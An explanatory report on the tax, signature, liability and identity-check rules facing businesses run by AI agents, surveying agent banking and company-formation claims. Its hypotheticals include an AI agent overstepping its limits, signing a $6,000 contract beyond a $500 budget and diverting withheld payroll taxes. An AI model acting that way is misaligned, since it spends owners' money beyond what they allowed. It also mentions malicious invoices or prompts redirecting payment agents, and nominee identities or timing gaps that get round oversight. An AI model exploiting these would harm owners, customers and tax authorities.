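The EU's version is a 2021 directive known as DAC7. Under the text published by the Council of the European Union (2021), platforms must report sellers who live or have their registered office in the EU. A seller of goods is exempt only if it makes fewer than 30 sales and receives no more than €2,000 in the year. Crossing either threshold makes a seller reportable, whereas an American seller has to cross both US thresholds.

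In June 2026 the European Commission (2026) proposed dropping the 30-sale test and raising the money limit to €3,000 (PwC, *European Commission publishes recast of all Directives on Administrative Cooperation*). The Commission expects this to exempt more than 10 million sellers, many of them people selling secondhand goods. The change would apply from January 2028 if the member states agree, according to the consulting firm Alvarez & Marsal (2026).

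The table compares the US federal limit with the EU limits, assuming the seller is based where each rule applies and ignoring platform fees. Prices are in dollars in the US column and euros in the others.

| Sales on one marketplace in a year | US: Form 1099-K | EU: DAC7 now | EU: DAC7 as proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 lamps at 40 | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| 30 lamps at 40 | Not reported | Reported | Not reported |
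| 480 lamps at 40 | Not reported | Reported | Reported |
| 600 lamps at 40 | Reported | Reported | Reported |
| 150 watches at 1,000 | Not reported | Reported | Reported |
| 12,000 software downloads at 20 | Reported | Apparently not reported | Apparently not reported |

The last row depends on how DAC7 defines the "goods" and "personal services" it covers. Goods are limited to tangible property, and personal services are work that people do at a customer's request. A ready-made program that customers download seems to be neither.

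The example company would not appear in these reports, however many lamps it sold to Germans. Its registered office is in Delaware and its tax number is American, so a platform would normally treat it as a non-EU seller, even if its owner lived in Berlin. She would still owe any German tax on her income, but the German authorities would not learn about it through DAC7.

For a company based in the EU, the platform collects the legal name, address, tax number and business registration number, but not the name of any director or owner. It must check these details against its own records and free official databases, and can rely on them for up to 36 months. It needs to ask for a government ID or similar proof only if a tax authority has suggested that a detail is wrong. If a seller doesn't provide its details after two reminders and at least 60 days, the platform must close the seller's account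 or withhold the seller's money.

The UK has the same small-seller exception, with a limit of about £1,700, according to *Selling goods or services on a digital platform* by HMRC, the UK tax authority. HMRC received data on about 1.5 million sellers for 2024 and 4 million for 2025, according to Tax Adviser's *Online platform reporting*. But HMRC said it had not yet taken compliance action in connection with this reporting by February 23, 2026.

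### Crypto

Governments have begun to extend this reporting to crypto. US brokers, including exchanges that hold customers' coins, now report sales on Form 1099-DA. They must also withhold 24% if a customer's tax number is missing, according to an IRS guide for payers. In the EU, another directive, DAC8, has required crypto firms to collect customers' tax details since January 2026, and the first reports are due in 2027. The UK began collecting similar data at the same time, under an international standard from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

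These rules depend on a firm standing between the buyer and the seller. Suppose 100 customers a month pay for the $20 tool in stablecoins, sent straight to a wallet the company controls. The company receives $24,000 a year, and no broker has anything to report. If the company sells the coins for dollars on an American exchange, the exchange may have to report the sale. If an AI agent spends the coins directly on computing, there may be no report. Investigators can often trace the payments on a public blockchain, but they need a reason to look and a way to connect the wallet to a person.

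### Sales tax and VAT

The company also has to collect taxes from its customers for the places where they live. Since a 2018 Supreme Court decision, US states can require this of sellers with no local presence. Most set a threshold of about $100,000 a year in sales to that state, which the company would reach after selling 5,000 copies of its tool. A few also count transactions, so 200 sales worth $4,000 could be enough. A company with a physical presence in a state, such as lamps stored in a warehouse, must collect the tax however little it sells there, according to Quaderno's *How to complete and submit Form SS-4 as a foreign company*. State registration forms usually ask for an owner or officer by name.

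The EU is stricter with foreign sellers of digital products, who owe value-added tax (VAT) from their first sale to a consumer there. If 50 Germans a month buy the tool for $20, including 19% VAT, about $3.19 of each payment is tax, and the company owes about $480 every three months. It can register in one EU country, file one quarterly return for the whole EU and pay online, without appointing anyone in Europe. The UK also taxes foreign digital sellers from the first sale, but it requires a separate registration.

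An online business needs a local representative mainly when it sells physical goods. A Delaware company that sells lamps on its own website and mails them to Germany can use an EU scheme to collect the VAT on parcels worth up to €150, but only through an intermediary based in the EU, who is also liable for the tax. If the company keeps stock in a European warehouse, it needs an ordinary VAT registration, and some countries require a non-EU company to appoint a tax representative who shares its liability. The representative can be a firm, but it has a strong reason to find out who its client is, since it may have to pay the client's tax.

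Many small sellers never deal with this because a platform does it for them. Under the EU's "deemed seller" rules, marketplaces already owe the VAT on two types of sale to consumers (VATupdate, *European Union a new VAT and customs regime for e-commerce platforms*, 2023). One is low-value imports, so the marketplace would normally pay the VAT on the lamps sold to Germans. App stores generally do the same for apps, and a merchant of record does it for sales from the company's own website.

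### How far these rules prevent anonymous business

Together these rules make it hard to run a sizable online business in the United States without giving a human's name. An EIN application needs one, and card processors report every sale. A seller that refuses to give a tax number can lose 24% of its revenue. The banks and payment firms that ask for the number also run their own identity checks, so a founder can't avoid giving a name just by staying below the tax thresholds.

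They are much weaker against someone who gives another person's name. The IRS asks who really controls the company but generally accepts the applicant's word, although a false statement can bring penalties. The nine Social Security numbers in the TIGTA audit show how many companies one identity can support before anyone intervenes. If the form named a willing nominee, the later reports would carry a genuine number and match the IRS's records.

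The reports also arrive too late to stop a payment. If the company sells a copy of its tool on January 2, 2027, its processor pays out the money within days but normally has until the end of March 2028 to report it to the IRS. European and British platforms report a little sooner, by January 31, 2028, according to HMRC's *Submit your digital platform report* and the EU directive. A business planning to disappear could close its account and spend the money more than a year before a tax officer noticed the missing return.

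Even a prompt income report can reveal only a mismatch between the income the processor reports and the income on the tax return. Suppose an AI agent runs the company, the owner signs an accurate return each year, and the tax is paid on time. If the processor reports $240,000 and the return shows the same amount before refunds, the IRS has little reason to look further. An audit might reveal that the owner knew nothing about the business, but careful records and prompt payment make an audit less likely, and software may be better at both than many human owners.

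## What a named person must sign and answer for

An AI agent can prepare the example company's tax return, but the company's owner still has to sign it. A signature identifies the signer, shows that they meant to adopt the document, and exposes them to a penalty if the document is false or they break a promise in it. Software can easily produce the mark itself. For example, an officer who files a corporation's US return electronically usually signs with a five-digit PIN, and can authorize the company's accountant to enter it.

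When software signs, each of these functions changes in a different way. A PIN or a click identifies an account, so someone may have to prove who was using it. Intent is harder to establish, because perhaps no human thought about that particular document. On this point, Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI* quotes official commentary on US law under which "the requisite intention flows from the programming and use of the machine". The signer's exposure depends on the penalty. People can owe money whatever they were thinking, but a court can rarely imprison them without proof of what they knew.

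### Tax returns and payroll taxes

By default, the example company's income goes on its owner's personal return, which she signs. If the company chose to pay tax as a corporation, the tax code would require its president, treasurer or another authorized officer to sign the return. The code refers to this signer as an "individual", so another company probably couldn't sign.

The officer declares under penalty of perjury that they have examined the return and that it is true to the best of their knowledge and belief. Willfully signing a return that one doesn't believe to be true is a felony punishable by up to three years in prison. The name on a return counts as evidence that the person signed it, unless they can show otherwise.

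A person can be liable for a company's unpaid payroll taxes without signing anything. US employers withhold income tax and the worker's share of Social Security and Medicare taxes from wages, and hold that money in trust for the government. If the company doesn't hand it over, the IRS can collect the full amount from any "responsible person" who willfully failed to pay it. A responsible person is usually someone who decides which bills the company pays, but it can also be another company with that power.

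Suppose the example company hires a designer for $4,000 a month and withholds $706 of it each month ($400 in income tax and $306 in Social Security and Medicare taxes). The AI agent that runs payroll spends the withheld money on advertising instead of sending it to the IRS. After a year the company owes $8,472 in withheld taxes, and if the owner knew they weren't being paid, the LLC would not protect her from personal liability for them.

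If she didn't know, she probably hasn't acted willfully. Once she finds out, she must use the company's available money to pay the taxes before its other bills, or she becomes personally liable. She may also be liable if she recklessly ignored an obvious risk, for example by letting the agent deal with the IRS's letters and never asking about them. An order from a superior doesn't excuse her. In *Howard v. United States* (1983), a federal appeals court held an executive liable even though his boss had told him not to pay.

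### A British director's duties

Every director of a UK company, whether a human or another company, must use reasonable care, skill and diligence, and must exercise independent judgment. A director who approved whatever an AI agent proposed could breach both duties. The duty of independent judgment has an exception for acts the company's constitution authorizes, so a constitution that required directors to follow software might weaken that duty, but the duty of care would remain.

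Directors can delegate work, but the English High Court held in 1999 that they must still supervise it. The case concerned the bank Barings, which a single trader's losses had destroyed. The court disqualified former Barings directors for failing to supervise work they had delegated. Disqualification can last up to 15 years.

Directors owe these duties to the company, so a sole owner who neglects them is unlikely to face a claim while the business is healthy. If the company becomes insolvent, a liquidator takes over and can sue her on its behalf.

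False filings are a more immediate risk. It is an offense to deliver a materially false document to Companies House, or to cause someone else to deliver it, without a reasonable excuse. The penalty is a fine, or up to two years in prison if the person knew the document was false. Companies can commit the offense as well as humans, and when one does, its officers can be guilty too. A director whose software files false accounts could face a fine even without knowing they were false, unless a court accepted that trusting the software was a reasonable excuse.

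### Someone in Europe who can be reached

The EU reaches foreign sellers through representatives and other local businesses. It does not require a Delaware company to have a European director. Most consumer goods, including the example company's desk lamps, must have a *responsible operator* based in the EU. This can be the manufacturer, an importer, an authorized representative or, if there is nobody else, the warehouse firm that ships the goods. The operator keeps the safety documents available, tells the authorities about dangers and cooperates with recalls. Its name and address must appear on the product, its packaging or an accompanying document.

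The operator may also have to pay for injuries. A 2024 directive covers products that go on sale after December 9, 2026. It lets a customer hurt by a defective lamp from outside the EU claim against the importer or the manufacturer's authorized representative without proving that either was careless. A firm that takes on either role has good reason to ask for test reports and proof of insurance.

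The Digital Services Act requires foreign *intermediary services*, such as websites that store or publish users' content, to appoint a legal representative in the EU. The example company would need one only if its software tool stored or published users' content in this way. Authorities can hold the representative liable for the service's breaches of the Act, and the service must give the representative the powers and resources to cooperate with authorities. The EU's data-protection law has a similar requirement, which probably does apply to the company because it regularly handles European customers' data. But that representative's liability is narrower. In *Rondon v LexisNexis* (2021), the English High Court held that customers could not sue the representative for the foreign company's breaches.

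| Role | Can a company fill it? | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Signer of a US corporate tax return | Probably not | Prison for a return the signer doesn't believe |
| Person responsible for US payroll taxes | Yes, but individuals can be liable too | The full amount withheld |
| Director of a UK company | Yes, but at least one director must be human | Damages and disqualification |
| Person who files documents with Companies House | Yes | A fine, or prison for a knowingly false filing |
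| Responsible operator for goods sold in the EU | Yes | Recalls and, for some operators, compensation for injuries |
| Legal representative under the Digital Services Act | Yes | Liability for the foreign service's breaches |

Only the tax return and the UK board clearly need a human. Delaware's draft AIC law would let a company sign filings under penalty of perjury. The European roles need a person or firm that the authorities can reach and that has something to lose, and an established firm may fill them better than an individual.

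### Contracts that no human has read

Ordinary contracts don't need a human signature. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, in the U.S. Code's *Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce*, prevents courts from rejecting a contract solely because an "electronic agent" helped make it, as long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". Every state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model law from 1999. The Massachusetts version, in the General Court's *Section 14*, lets two electronic agents form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed the electronic agents' actions".

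The contract binds whoever uses the software, as it would in DeMott's account of agency law. The user can be a company, so an LLC with no human in charge could still owe money under a contract its software made. But these laws only remove objections to a contract being electronic. Proskauer notes that ordinary contract law still determines whether the parties reached an agreement and whether its terms are enforceable.

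Suppose the example company's agent mistakenly orders 1,000 lamps at $15 each instead of 100, and the supplier's software accepts the order. The company has probably agreed to pay $15,000 instead of $1,500. It might not have to pay for the full order if the supplier had reason to know of the mistake, for instance because the company had never ordered more than 100 lamps before.

UETA gives more protection to humans who make mistakes. If a customer accidentally orders 11 lamps from the company's agent and gets no chance to correct the order, she can cancel it. She must tell the company promptly, follow its reasonable instructions for returning the lamps, and not have benefited from them. The company's terms of sale can't remove this right. But the rule doesn't cover mistakes made by software, so a shopper whose own AI agent ordered 11 lamps would have to rely on general contract law.

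The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* also concludes that UETA applies to shopping agents built on language models. UETA's drafters had simpler programs in mind, though they foresaw that courts might have to adapt the law to software that learned. *Delegating to Machines*, a set of slides on the law of AI agents, raises another uncertainty. UETA applies only when both sides have agreed to deal electronically, and a merchant that accepts online orders from people may not have agreed to deal with their agents.

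### The user, the agent and Amazon

Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over Comet, a web browser with an assistant that can shop on Amazon through a customer's account. Comet sends screenshots from the customer's computer to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on what to do next. Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a trial court ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant off Amazon's site while the case continued. The dispute led to what Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) describes as the first federal appeals ruling on AI agents and computer-access law.

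The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, canceled that order on August 4, 2026. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc.*, Judge Smith (2026) reasoned that the Act punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without authorization, and that the assistant is "a tool, not a person". Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's directly. The customer accessed Amazon with the assistant's help. On September 10 the court left the ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

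The court decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win on this point, on the evidence so far. Smith wrote that the court was not creating a new legal regime for AI agents or deciding whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways, such as for causing harm. The court also left open whether a provider with more control over its agent might count as accessing the site. The assistant acted on a customer's request, so the decision offers little guidance on an agent that runs a shop for months without instructions.

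The court also did not hold customers responsible for everything their agents do. It rejected Amazon's argument partly because accepting it could have exposed ordinary users to criminal charges for helping Perplexity.

The court expressly noted in its opinion that Amazon can still set rules by contract. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon filed a new complaint against Perplexity on September 21, relying more on Amazon's terms of use. Amazon had also just blocked Muse, Meta's AI assistant, and told customers in a message that an unauthorized agent breaches the conditions they agreed to. A business owner who lets an agent use her marketplace account may therefore lose the account even if she breaks no hacking law.

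### Three difficult cases

Suppose the agent prepares the owner's tax return and mistakenly leaves out $50,000 of income, and she signs it without reading it. She owes the unpaid tax, perhaps $12,000, and the IRS can add a 20% penalty for negligence, which would be $2,400. Blaming the software is unlikely to work. In *Bunney v. Commissioner* (2000), the US Tax Court rejected a similar excuse, observing that tax software is only as good as the information its user enters.

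A criminal conviction is much less likely. The government would have to prove that she didn't believe the return was true, or that she suspected it was false and deliberately avoided finding out. If the agent had a long record of accurate returns, she would have an honest reason to trust it. Her declaration that she had examined the return would be untrue, but prosecutors would probably not bring a case over that alone.

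**The agent goes beyond its task.** An owner tells an AI agent to spend up to $500 on advertising, and the agent also signs a one-year, $6,000 hosting contract through the company's account. If an employee had signed it, the company would be bound as long as its own conduct had led the host to reasonably believe the employee had authority. *Delegating to Machines* suggests that a merchant could believe the same of an AI agent that acts through the user's own account. The host never saw the $500 limit, so the company would probably have to pay.

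The owner might then try to recover the money from the agent's developer, but Proskauer notes that the terms for early AI devices generally disclaimed responsibility for what the products did. The Harvard JOLT Digest's commentary on the Amazon case proposes that a provider should no longer be able to rely on its user's permission once its agent serves the provider instead of the user. That seems a sensible limit, but it wouldn't help an owner whose agent was serving the owner and made a bad decision.

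**The signer lives abroad and owns nothing.** A company owes customers $50,000 and has $2,000 in the bank. Its only officer signed every form correctly but lives abroad and has no savings. Foreign courts generally have no treaty obligation to enforce American judgments, and most countries won't collect another country's taxes unless a treaty requires it. Extradition is possible for serious fraud, but many countries don't extradite their own citizens.

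In this case the signature still identifies someone, and may show real intent, but the signer faces almost no real threat of being held to it. Singapore and Australia reduce the problem by requiring a resident director, and the EU by requiring a local operator for goods. A payment processor's reserve may work better than either, because the processor already holds the money.

### Does liability without control make people supervise?

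Critics regard a human who signs for software's decisions as a scapegoat. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. In her examples, people take the blame for failures of automated systems they had little control over. A nominee who signs for an AI-run company could be in the same position, and punishing them would not change what the software does.

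The opposite view is that someone should answer for an agent's independent decisions, because otherwise companies could escape liability by supervising their agents less. *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) endorses a Stanford paper's argument that autonomy should not, by itself, create a gap in responsibility. Courts cannot order software to pay damages (PYMNTS, *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes*, 2026), so a user, a developer, a platform or the victim has to bear the cost.

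Whether liability leads an owner to check an agent's work depends partly on how much money each hour of checking saves. Suppose an agent prepares 200 documents a month, each takes five minutes to check, and one in 1,000 contains a mistake that costs $5,000. Checking them all takes about 17 hours a month and prevents an average loss of $1,000, or roughly $60 for each hour. If the agent improves until only one document in 10,000 has such a mistake, an hour of checking saves only $6. Many owners would then reasonably stop checking and accept the occasional loss.

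It seems fair that the owner should pay for the agent's mistakes, even those she couldn't have caught, because she chose to use it and profits from it. Employers already pay for many of their workers' mistakes on the same principle. Being liable also gives her a reason to choose a reliable agent, limit its spending and buy insurance. Financial liability can therefore work even if the signer hasn't read everything, as long as she can pay.

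The threat of prison works less well when the signer can plausibly claim ignorance. Richard Scrushy, chief executive of the US hospital company HealthSouth, was the first to stand trial under a 2002 law that makes the heads of listed companies certify their accounts. A jury acquitted him in 2005, even though all five of the company's former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty and some had testified against him. Civil cases require less proof, and in 2009 a judge ordered him to pay HealthSouth nearly $2.9 billion in a suit that shareholders had brought on its behalf. If software had committed the fraud, there might have been no finance chiefs to testify against him.

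The same 2002 law requires executives to certify that they have set up and evaluated controls over the company's reporting, in addition to certifying that the reports are accurate. The owner of an AI-run business could similarly certify that the agent has a spending limit, that someone reviews its logs and that a named person can shut it down. This would be a better use of her signature than claiming to have read every document, because she could make these statements honestly and an investigator could check whether they were true.

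## What AI agents have done at these steps so far

Since April 2026 several companies have announced that AI agents can form companies or open bank accounts, and one developer says his agent founded a company by itself. Almost all the evidence comes from firms that sell these services or from their investors. Their announcements usually make clear who filled in the forms, but are often much vaguer about whose identity passed the checks and who can stop a payment.

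### Meow's agents apply, and a person takes the selfie

On April 8, 2026, the San Francisco fintech Meow launched what it called the first agentic banking platform, according to The Next Web's *Meow Technologies launches the first agentic banking platform for AI agents*. A business owner tells an AI model such as Claude or ChatGPT to read Meow's instructions and set up an account. In Meow's launch post, *AI Agents Can Now Open and Run Your Business Bank Account*, Crawford (2026) wrote that the agent can then apply, "complete KYC", get approved, issue cards, pay contractors and send invoices. Grasshopper Bank provides the accounts because Meow is not a bank, according to Meow's *Form a business and bank account with your AI agent*, so the federal rules on identifying a company's owners apply.

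The agent can't pass the identity check on its own, although the words "complete KYC" suggest that it can. Two weeks after the launch, Archetype, a venture firm that had invested in Meow, described its own trial in *Meow Lets AI Agents Open and Run Bank Accounts* (2026). Given one prompt, the agent worked through the application until it reached the verification documents, which a human had to sign off. Archetype added that the agent is not the legal account holder, and that US banking law requires the holder to be a human or a verified company. As an investor, Archetype has reason to exaggerate what the agent can do, so these admissions are more convincing than its praise.

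Meow's chief executive has since set out the process in more detail. According to Arvanaghi (2026), in *Business Banking Account for an LLC*, it works like this:

1. The agent signs up with a business email address. Meow sends a passcode, which the agent reads because the owner has given it access to the inbox.
2. The agent submits the company's details and names its beneficial owners.
3. The agent sends the owner a link from Plaid, a firm that verifies identities. The owner enters a Social Security number, photographs a driver's license and takes a selfie, which takes about five minutes in all.
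4. Once the checks clear, Meow gives the agent a digital key that lets it view the account and request payments.

Arvanaghi calls the third step "the one step that requires a human". The agent receives only the owner's pass or fail result, not the number or the photographs. Meow's developer guide also requires every application to name a signer with a title such as chief executive or managing member.

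The agent saves the owner a lot of typing, but Meow's own instructions show that a human still has to sign. Some press coverage claimed otherwise. Miami Herald's *AI agents can now open bank accounts and move your money* said banks had always wanted a human to sign, then announced that "that lock just came off".

### Who approves the payments

By default, a Meow agent can prepare a payment, but the owner gets a notification and must approve it before the money is sent. Meow enforces this limit in its own systems, so a tricked agent still can't send money without approval. An owner who accepts the risk can switch to full autonomy, which lets the agent make payments without approval.

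The company gives two accounts of what the default covers. *The One-Prompt Business* (Arvanaghi, 2026) says in one place that every movement of funds needs human approval, and in another that only transactions above a threshold set by the owner do. The difference would matter to an owner whose agent makes many small payments.

Federal rules require the bank to verify the people behind the company, but they don't require a human to approve each payment. An owner could therefore spend five minutes on the identity check, turn off payment approvals and have little more to do with the account unless the bank raised a question.

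Meow's view of that risk has changed. In April, Arvanaghi (2026) argued in *Why Every Bank Account Will Be Opened by an AI Agent* that agents don't get fooled by phishing emails. By June he was warning that someone could use a malicious invoice to try to redirect an agent's payments, and he named the permission limits as the main protection. The June warning is sounder, because an agent that reads invoices has to process text written by strangers.

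### Can the agent form the company too?

In Arvanaghi (2026), *AI Agents Can Now Form Your Company*, Meow announced in late May that agents could also create the company that would own the account. Ten days later, a Meow employee published a walkthrough, Crawford (2026), *Form Your LLC in Claude*. By his account, Claude filed the papers for a Delaware LLC, applied to the IRS for a tax number and submitted the bank application. It then issued a card with a $5,000 monthly cap and sent an invoice.

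Crawford calls the identity check the only human step, but he describes several others. He chose the type of company, the state and the name, answered questions about where the company's money came from, and gave the agent the customer, amount and description for the invoice. Most of these are ordinary business decisions that an agent could make. But the customer was a friend who had agreed to receive the invoice, so the walkthrough shows an agent sending an invoice but not finding someone to pay it.

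Two days later, Arvanaghi wrote that fully automated LLC formation "doesn't exist yet" and was on Meow's roadmap. He advised founders to use Stripe Atlas or Clerky, two formation services whose filing process still needs human input, and to expect the tax number in one to two weeks. This contradicts his announcement and his colleague's walkthrough. He may have drafted the article before the launch. On its product page, Meow makes a more modest claim, that the agent starts the formation process and gathers the details.

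Software could quite plausibly have filed a Delaware certificate, because the form asks for so little. The tax number is harder to get without a human. Crawford doesn't say who was listed as the responsible party on the IRS application, but it was presumably Crawford himself, as the verified owner. A foreign founder with no US taxpayer number could not have applied online.

### One selfie for several companies

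Meow doesn't repeat the identity check for each new company. Crawford (2026) explains in *Founder Identity Verification* that an owner's verified profile carries over, so the agent doesn't ask again for a Social Security number, a license or a selfie. Meow also encourages customers to give each agent its own LLC and bank account.

Suppose the owner of the example business follows that advice and forms ten more companies, one for each of ten agents. If she has already passed the check, she doesn't need to take another selfie for them. The IRS's limit of one tax number per responsible party per day would spread the applications over ten days, but an agent can wait. An investigator who looked into any of the companies could still find her, but she might know very little about what most of them did.

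The human effort this system requires therefore depends on the number of people behind the companies, not the number of companies. This is convenient for an honest founder with several projects, but it also makes a willing person's identity more valuable to anyone who wants to run many companies in that person's name.

### Manfred and the missing name

The boldest claim came from ClawBank, a small project that builds financial services for AI agents. On May 1, 2026, it announced on X that its agent, Manfred, had formed a US company without being directly told to. The post cited an Ohio registration for Aineko LLC, according to JBizNews. ClawBank also said the agent had applied for its own EIN and held an insured US bank account and a crypto wallet (Griffin, 2026, *ClawBank AI Manfred forms its own US corporation and gets bank account*).

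Much of the coverage goes back to a CoinDesk story, which TodayOnChain's *AI agent forms its own company, gets ready to trade crypto* summarizes. According to Claw Times, CoinDesk's main source was the agent's developer, Justice Conder, who emailed a statement and gave a video interview. Gadget Review's *AI Agent Files Its Own Company Papers and Opened a Crypto Wallet* quotes his fairly careful claim that "to the company's knowledge" this was the first time an agent had formed its own corporation. The agent's X account was less careful, and declared that the agent did not need permission to exist.

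BlockEden.xyz's *Manfred Has an EIN*, a blog post from a company that sells blockchain infrastructure, goes further and claims that no human signed the founding documents. That is hard to reconcile with Ohio law. Under the Ohio Revised Code's *Section 1706.16 Articles of organization* (2021), one or more "persons" must sign the papers that create an LLC, and the company's statutory agent, Ohio's name for a registered agent, must sign a written acceptance. Software is not a person, so someone else must have been the legal signer, even if Manfred typed the name. A company could have been the signer or the agent, and the papers need not name the owner, so even a genuine entry in Ohio's register might not identify the human behind Aineko.

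BlockEden.xyz reports that Manfred applied for a tax number through the IRS's online portal and got it in seconds. The IRS issues numbers that quickly only when the responsible party has a Social Security number or an individual taxpayer number. Manfred can have neither, so if the story is accurate, the application almost certainly contained a human's number.

ClawBank doesn't appear to have publicly named the responsible party, and the IRS keeps these applications confidential. According to BlockEden.xyz, either the form named a human, perhaps Conder, and Manfred completed the paperwork for a company that a person officially controls, or the form was inaccurate. The first seems much more likely, since a developer seeking publicity had little reason to put a false statement on a federal form and then announce the filing.

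The bank account raises the same question, because the bank had to verify at least one individual who controlled the company. In a manifesto published before the Ohio registration, Manfred already claimed to have a bank account, according to JBizNews. No bank could have opened that account for a company that did not yet exist. The agent may have been using someone else's account, or may have acquired a second account later.

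An Ohio LLC did not have to report its owners under the Corporate Transparency Act, because FinCEN had already exempted domestic companies. BlockEden.xyz also believes the Act would force the company to name a human owner, which does not account for this exemption.

ClawBank announced in the same post that other agents could now use its tools to launch companies, so Manfred's story was also an advertisement. Conder had built an agent and connected it to tools for exactly this purpose, though "without any direct instruction" may be true of the final prompt. Naïve, a rival that sells software for running autonomous businesses, is more open about the human role. It tells customers that state filings, tax numbers and bank accounts all depend on someone who has passed an identity check. The sample code in its documentation registers an invented founder, Alice Smith, as the full owner and the responsible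 party.

### ANNA's agent and an unnamed customer

ANNA Money, a British firm that provides business accounts and registers companies, tested an AI agent on its own website. FF News published the company's announcement, *ANNA Money Becomes First UK Financial Institution to Prove LLM/Agent Capability*. The agent posed as a human customer and entered the new company's details, logged in, completed identity checks, paid the fee and submitted the application to Companies House. It then confirmed that a business account was open, with a virtual card ready to use. Boris Diakonov, ANNA's co-founder, called it extraordinary that this had worked the first time.

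ANNA doesn't say whose identity the agent used or what the checks involved. An employee may have given the agent genuine documents to upload, or taken a selfie, as Meow's customers do. If the agent passed a live face check with nobody in front of the camera, the test would have exposed a serious weakness. ANNA doesn't clearly claim that this happened, and a firm with legal duties to identify its customers would be unlikely to advertise it.

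Every UK company needs at least one human director, so the application should have named one. ANNA doesn't name the company, so outsiders can't look up its director on the public register. ANNA also gives no date for its "recent tests". If they took place before Companies House began verifying new directors' identities in November 2025, the only identity checks may have been ANNA's own.

ANNA is building a version of its service for agents. It expects AI assistants to register companies and open accounts "for their users", so it is planning for customers who delegate the paperwork, not for agents that have no user.

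### Ant's accounts for agents

Ant International, a payments company based in Singapore, introduced Account for Agent in September 2026. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Are Getting Their Own Bank Accounts* (2026) describes it as a business account that an AI agent can "hold". Ant verifies which agent is using the account and monitors what it does, and the business behind the agent can intervene. The legal customer is presumably that business rather than the agent.

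The check on the agent is new, however, because banks and processors have so far asked which people are behind a company, while Ant also wants to know which software is acting for it. Eight days before PYMNTS's report, Ant, Mastercard and Visa said they had begun work on a shared framework for such "Know-Your-Agent" checks, according to Business Wire's *Ant International, Mastercard and Visa Initiate Collaboration on Know-Your-Agent Interoperability* (2026). Each network would keep its own procedures for verifying agents. Such a check could help a shop distinguish an authorized shopping agent from an impostor, but it would not show that the business using the agent was honest or that its named owner was the real one.

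Ant also promises to cover all losses when a malicious prompt tricks an agent or the agent misreads an instruction. The company using the agent would normally bear those losses. If Ant's terms are as broad as its promise, it will have a strong financial reason to monitor the agents, perhaps a stronger one than an owner who has stopped reading the logs. The promise might not cover losses from a bad deal made by an agent that understood its instructions.

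### What people did for the AI-run shops

Agents make most of the daily decisions in the shops and online stores they run, so these businesses look more independent than Meow's accounts. Quinn reports that at Andon Market in San Francisco, the agent Luna decides on stock and prices, hires workers and writes the store's monthly blog updates. But Andon Labs took the legal and financial steps in its experiments. It signed the Stockholm café's lease, formally employs Luna's workers and supplied the accounts for the 15 online businesses. Its staff must have signed papers and passed checks on the company's behalf.

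### What the companies have not tested

In every case in the table, software did much of the work, but none of the companies has shown an agent completing these steps without a human or an established company backing it.

| Case | Who did the paperwork | Whose identity was used | Who controls payments | Main source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meow account | The agent | The owner's | The owner approves them by default | Meow and an investor |
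| Meow company formation | The agent, though Meow's own posts disagree | The founder's | The same default | Meow |
| Manfred | The agent | Not public | Not public | ClawBank's developer |
| ANNA test | The agent | Not stated | The agent paid the registration fee | ANNA |
| Ant's agent accounts | Not stated | The agent's, and presumably the business's | The agent, within set permissions | Ant |
| Andon Labs' businesses | Andon Labs, for the lease and accounts | Presumably that of Andon Labs or its staff | The agent, from accounts it received | Andon Labs |

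Companies with a product to sell tend to publish their successes. If an agent succeeds at only one application in five, a company that tries five times still has about a 67% chance of at least one success to report. ANNA reports that its agent succeeded on the first attempt, but none of these companies has published a failure rate or said how many agents' applications a bank refused.

The people in these demonstrations also wanted the checks to succeed. Crawford had a genuine license and was willing to photograph himself, so his walkthrough can't show how the same check would handle a stolen identity or a nominee who had never seen the business. The companies that run these checks are best placed to test them against impostors, but they have good reason to keep the results private, because publishing them could embarrass the company and its bank.

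Most of the reports also end on the day the company or account opens. Conder expected Manfred to start trading crypto by itself by the end of May, but a bank may not ask questions until it sees unusual transactions. Someone with nothing to sell could run a more useful test by counting every attempt, disclosing whose identity the agent used and checking six months later whether the account was still open.

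## Checks made once and duties that last

When an owner photographs her license and takes a selfie for Meow's agent, she passes a *one-time gate*. The check establishes who she is at that moment and isn't repeated unless something triggers a new one. *Continuing accountability* is a named person's duty to stay reachable and answer for the business for as long as it runs. To confirm that she is meeting that duty, a bank or an official would have to check that she is still there, in control and answering messages.

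Three tests show how much a lasting duty demands of a person:

1. **What triggers a new check?** It may be a date, an event such as a change of owner, or nothing at all.
2. **Does the check need a live person, or only a stored credential?** A password, a PIN or a scan of a passport is a stored credential, because software can keep it and present it. A video call needs a person.
3. **What happens if nobody responds?** The business may lose its account, pay a penalty or notice no difference.

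A duty is strongest when the check comes on a fixed date, only a live person can pass it, and the business is stopped if no one responds. None of the example company's ten steps meets all three conditions.

### How much human time the business needs

The table applies the tests to each step and estimates how long the owner must be present. The estimates assume that she lives in the United States and has a Social Security number, and that the company uses one bank, one processor, one app store and one marketplace. They also assume one tax return a year, no lawsuits, and no questions from anyone after sign-up. An AI agent fills in every form and holds the passwords, so the owner's time counts only when she must prove her identity or personally adopt a statement. The minutes are rough guesses, based partly on Meow's figure of about five minutes for an identity check.

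| Step | What triggers a new check | Live person or stored credential | If nobody responds | Type | Minutes in first year / later years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Form the company | Nothing at the state | Stored details | The registered agent may resign if it has no contact | Gate, with a duty to keep a contact | 5 / 0 |
| 2. Get a tax number | Nothing, unless the company reports a change | Stored details | Usually nothing soon | Gate | 5 / 0 |
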